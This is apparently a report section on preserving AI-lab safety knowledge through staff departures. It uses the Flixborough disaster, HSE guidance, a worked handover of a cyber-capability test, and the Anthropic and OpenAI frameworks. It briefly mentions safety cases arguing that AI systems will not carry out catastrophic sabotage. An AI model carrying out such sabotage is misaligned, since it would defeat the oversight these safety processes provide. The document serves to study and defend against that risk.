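### What companies have good reason to keep secret

A laboratory can lose years of investment if a departing employee takes its training methods to a competitor. It also holds customers' private data and the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Some safety information is dangerous to publish. If the evaluator in the example published her transcripts to prove her claim, she would also be publishing instructions for making a pathogen. An engineer who described an unrepaired security flaw might help someone exploit it.

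These are good reasons to send sensitive evidence to a regulator before the public, as all three sets of rules do. They are weaker when the regulator lacks the expertise or legal power to act, which is a larger problem in the United States than in the EU. For example, California's attorney general may receive a well-founded report about a danger that breaks no law and have no obvious way to stop it.

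Trade secrets and security do not justify a promise never to criticise a company, because a confidentiality agreement already covers the secrets. A non-disparagement agreement mainly restricts opinions and facts that are already public. Broad confidentiality rules can also leave staff unsure what they may disclose, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests. An agreement could instead list what is secret, such as weights, training methods, customers' data and unrepaired flaws, and state explicitly that staff may disclose any of it to a regulator.

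## How organisations keep safety knowledge when people leave

An exit agreement limits what people can tell outsiders after they leave, but their employer can ask them anything until their last day. Hazardous industries have a routine for deciding what to ask, which engineers call management of organisational change. Before a change in staffing or structure, the company works out which safety tasks the change affects and makes sure someone competent will still do them. An explosion at an English chemical factory in 1974 shows why this matters.

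### The vacant post at Flixborough

The Nypro factory at Flixborough made an ingredient of nylon. Part of the process sent hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors. According to the official inquiry report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the works engineer left early in 1974 and Nypro had not replaced him by June. He was a chartered mechanical engineer, and nobody else on site had comparable training and authority.

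Nypro knew this was a weakness and was looking for a successor. It told the remaining engineers to call J. F. Hughes, an engineer at one of the factory's part-owners, if they had problems. Meanwhile the services engineer, whose qualifications were mainly electrical, coordinated the department. The inquiry concluded that Nypro should not have asked him to do this, even briefly.

On 27 March staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, which had a crack about six feet long. At a meeting the next day, managers and engineers decided to remove the reactor and connect its neighbours with a temporary pipe. Only one of them was seriously worried about restarting without knowing the cause of the crack or inspecting the other reactors. They treated the pipe as routine plumbing. But the openings it connected were at different heights, so the pipe had to bend, and pressure in a bent pipe would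 push sideways on the flexible bellows at each end. Nobody calculated whether the bellows could withstand this. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. The plant restarted on 1 April.

On 1 June the pipe assembly failed, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

The inquiry thought that a qualified works engineer with enough authority would have refused to restart the plant until staff had inspected the other reactors and explained the crack. Hughes testified that he would have done the same, but nobody had asked him. Those checks would have taken several days. The inquiry believed that someone would have noticed at least some of the pipe's faults in that time, though it could not be certain. The evidence linking the vacancy to the deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence linking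 the transfer of engineering work to the loss of Columbia, but it still depends on a judgement about what an absent engineer would have done.

Engineers still argue about why the pipe failed when it did, after two months in use. Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, describes later experiments in which water mixed with hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden rise in pressure. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* mentions a possible fire at a neighbouring pipe, an explanation the inquiry had rejected as far too unlikely. Turney quotes an industrial chemist's view that a well-built plant would probably have survived the surge from the water, so the water theory doesn't excuse the pipe's design.

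### Six steps for a change in staffing

In 2003, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guidance called *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. In it, HSE observes that companies often examine changes to their staff less thoroughly than changes to their equipment. HSE cites a 1992 fire that killed five employees at the chemical company Hickson & Welch. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had organised a dangerous cleaning job under an overworked manager.

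Applied to one person's departure, the guidance comes down to six steps:

1. Describe the change, including anything else that is changing at the same time. HSE advises against making many changes at once.
2. List the safety tasks it affects. These include occasional duties, such as a role in emergencies, and informal ones that no job description mentions.
3. Name the person who will take over each task, and check that they have enough hours to do it.
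4. Check that person's competence against criteria set in advance.
5. Set a handover period, with experienced supervision and extra cover while people train.
6. Review the result. HSE suggests doing this six months to a year later, because the effects can be subtle or slow to appear.

HSE also recommends that someone independent challenge the plan, since managers find it hard to be objective about a change they want. British nuclear operators had stricter duties. They had to keep a register of who did which safety tasks and get HSE's agreement before making the most significant changes. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to justify its merger of safety and research teams to a regulator before July 2026.

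In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Mundy reports that industry still applies the practice inconsistently to staffing. People can resign at any time, and some kinds of competence are hard to measure. HSE bases its advice on accidents and its experience of companies, not on a comparison of accident rates with and without the six steps, so the case for them is plausible but unquantified.

### A resignation six weeks before a release

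Suppose only one person maintains the computer break-in test with a threshold of 40, and she resigns six weeks before the lab plans to release a model. She will work four weeks' notice, so the lab will have to run the final test without her.

The departing engineer is the only person who has run the test alone, a fact her manager might leave out by describing the change as "one engineer leaves". Talking with her about her last three rounds of testing produces a more useful list of tasks.

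| Task | Who takes it | Check before she leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the test on a new model | A colleague who has helped her before | He repeats the previous model's test alone and gets nearly the same score |
| Find attempts that the scoring program misjudged | The same colleague and a second reader | They mark 100 old transcripts without seeing her marks, then discuss the differences with her |
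| Repair the test when it breaks | An infrastructure engineer | She breaks a copy on purpose and the engineer mends it |
| Explain why the threshold is 40 | The head of the team | He writes down the reasons and she corrects them |
| Delay the release if the result is unclear | A named safety executive | The executive works through an invented case, such as a score of 39 with several crashed attempts |

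The second task could decide whether the model needs extra safeguards. Suppose the scoring program counts 76 successes in 200 attempts, a score of 38, but she would have found six more among the supposed failures. The correct score is then 41, which is over the threshold. A successor who can run the program but can't recognise its mistakes would report 38.

The last task matters because the colleague needs authority as well as knowledge, and the stand-in at Flixborough had neither. The lab also has to take other work away from the colleague while they learn the test. The Flixborough inquiry found that an excessive workload had led an otherwise reliable engineer into error.

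In the first week, the departing employee and her manager make the list. In the second and third weeks, her colleague runs the test with her, and in the fourth he runs it alone while she can still answer questions. At the end of the fourth week, someone outside the team compares his results with the criteria. If the colleague has failed, the lab can postpone the release, ask an outside evaluator who knows the test to run it, or pay the departing employee for a few days' help after she leaves, though this may be impossible if she is joining a competitor. The lab should not lower the criteria to meet the release date.

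The lab should review the handover before its next release, which may come sooner than HSE's six months, and then again within a year.

### Sharing the work before anyone resigns

The lab would have had a much easier six weeks if two people had already been maintaining the test. Chua and Ajila recommend that at least three developers understand each critical part of a system well enough to operate it, and that they learn by working in rotating pairs. They also warn that companies often discourage sharing unintentionally, because praising the only developer who can fix an emergency at 3 a.m. gives that developer a reason not to teach anyone else.

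If each maintainer has an 18% chance of leaving within a year, roughly the average loss calculated earlier from OpenAI's retention rate, an organisation with two maintainers has about a 3% chance of losing both, and one with three has about a 0.6% chance of losing them all. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they often don't. If a second maintainer has a 50% chance of following the first to a new company, the chance of losing both is at least 9%.

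Older projects can still depend on a few people. In most of the open-source projects that Shafiq and colleagues studied, regardless of age, knowledge of the most important topics was concentrated in a few key people. Shared knowledge also has to be kept up, because people forget skills they seldom use. A second maintainer who watched a safety test once last year may be little help, so both maintainers should take turns running it for real releases.

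### Written reasons and incident records

Software teams sometimes keep decision records, which are short notes of what they decided and why. A useful record for the threshold would also list the alternatives the team rejected and what would make the team reconsider. A successor could then use the record to answer the product manager who wants to raise the threshold to 45.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 and explained why on its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026). Readers could take the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic meant doubling the rate of progress in what AI can do. Because the explanation is published, someone who joins the company next year can learn what the threshold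 means and which misreading to avoid without having to find the person who wrote it.

Records of mistakes are useful for the same reason. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It thought the effect was probably small, but a successor who compares new scores with the old ones needs to know that the old ones may be too low. Chua and Ajila suggest making records of failures searchable, then turning recurring problems into automatic alerts or checklist items. An alert is more dependable than a report because it can reach a new employee who doesn't know the report exists.

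An alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI missed early signals in 2026 even though the information was recent and the people who had it had apparently not left. Records also have to survive an accident. The Flixborough explosion destroyed the control room's charts, and the inquiry recommended something like an aircraft's black box.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore and railway operators have had to write them. In its 2003 guidance, HSE told offshore operators to consider whether an organisational change affected the safety management described in their safety case, and told railway operators to revise theirs when they planned such a change.

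A safety case can show where a lab depends on one person. Suppose a lab argues that its model can't help novices break into computers because it scored 38. This assumes that the score is right, and therefore that an experienced reader has checked the supposed failures. If the lab records only the score, nobody can tell from the record that the argument loses support when that reader resigns. If it also records the assumptions, people can see which part of the argument someone has to replace before the lab can rely on the result again.

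Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, recommends that all developers of the most capable models be required to make such arguments, including a strong case that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet all its industry-wide recommendations alone, but it commits to publishing reports on its models' risks and having outsiders review some of them.

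The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to reach a particular conclusion. A new employee may also find a polished argument harder to question than a page of rough notes. Outside reviewers help, especially if the same ones return and can ask why an assumption from last year's argument has disappeared.

### AI tools that supply missing reasons

Chua and Ajila propose using language models to reconstruct lost reasons from code and its history, and to turn old chat messages into instructions for handling emergencies. This could save a successor weeks of reading.

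An invented reason can be hard to detect. Suppose the threshold rose from 30 to 40 on the day someone repaired the scoring program. A model might write that the repair made the higher threshold necessary, when two managers had agreed on 40 as a compromise. The explanation fits the dates, so a careful reader could easily believe it. Once it is in the company's records, a later model may use it as evidence.

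Chua and Ajila recommend having people review whatever a model adds to the records and labelling it as model-written. The lab can also require a link to the message or code change behind each reason the model gives, and mark any reason without one as a guess. The best reviewer is the person who made the decision, so the model is most useful during that person's notice period.

A lab could measure how often its tool is wrong, which Chua and Ajila's simulation can't show. It could choose 20 old decisions whose reasons it knows, hide the records that explain them, and ask the tool for the reasons. If the tool confidently gives six wrong answers, staff will know how far to trust it on decisions nobody can explain.

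Heavy use of these tools might also weaken the knowledge they are supposed to preserve. Developers who always ask a model how a system works may stop learning it themselves. Chua and Ajila therefore suggest setting aside time to work on important systems without AI.

### Whether the records are worth the time

Developers often regard this work as a distraction from their real jobs, as Chua and Ajila acknowledge, and documents go out of date as systems change. Robillard's interviews support the complaint, since people lost handover recordings or couldn't follow their own notes. Written guidance also failed to help at Flixborough, where nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's published guide, although its clear instructions and diagrams would have shown the engineers that their pipe was unsafe.

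But the guide failed because nobody qualified knew to look for it, and writing less would not have solved that. This failure is a reason to have the successor use each document while its author is still there, as in the handover above.

Documents also go out of date at different speeds. Instructions for running a test may be wrong after the next update, so it makes sense to keep them short or generate them from the code. A record of why the company made a decision stays accurate even if it later makes a different one. Policies can change quickly, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It logs the changes, so the old versions remain useful to someone asking how a rule came about.

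Writing down a reason need not take long. In an invented example, if a note takes half an hour to write and saves a successor two working days of searching, writing notes saves time overall when more than one in 32 is needed. Nobody appears to have measured these times in an AI lab. For a threshold that helps decide whether a dangerous model is released, the consequences of a wrong guess matter far more than staff time.

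Mundy warns that people will try to bypass an inefficient process, or that it may delay safety improvements. HSE's answer is to match the effort to the hazard. The six steps are worth following in full when the only maintainer of a dangerous-capability test leaves, but a short conversation may be enough for one of a website's five maintainers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI provide for

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report possible breaches. Staff know whom to tell when there is a named post, but Nypro had one too, and its trouble began when the post was vacant. A commitment of this kind is much stronger if it also names a deputy who can delay a release while the company looks for a successor.

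In the July 2026 version, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. The logs would help a successor find out who changed a safeguard and when, though not necessarily why. Since April, Anthropic has also had to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. The trustees may remember commitments that departing staff made.

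OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, and management makes the final decisions on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI (2026) calls the framework the foundation of the company's approach to serious risks, in a document explaining how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

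When OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leadership rotated in one-year terms to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives." The framework did not name the group's members. The former employee who could never tell what OpenAI had promised also didn't know who was working on it. A register like the one nuclear operators keep would solve that problem without requiring OpenAI to publish any names.

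Rotation has an advantage over waiting for someone to resign, because OpenAI knows the date of each handover in advance and the previous leader normally stays at the company. Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for about two months by mid-April 2025, so her term should have ended around February 2026. If OpenAI kept to the schedule, her successor had about five months to ask Agarwal questions before Agarwal left in July.

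A one-year term is short, though. If the effects of an organisational change can take six months to a year to appear, a leader may step down just as the results of her early decisions become visible. OpenAI could keep the fresh perspective and lose less knowledge by having each new leader work alongside the old one for a few months before taking over.
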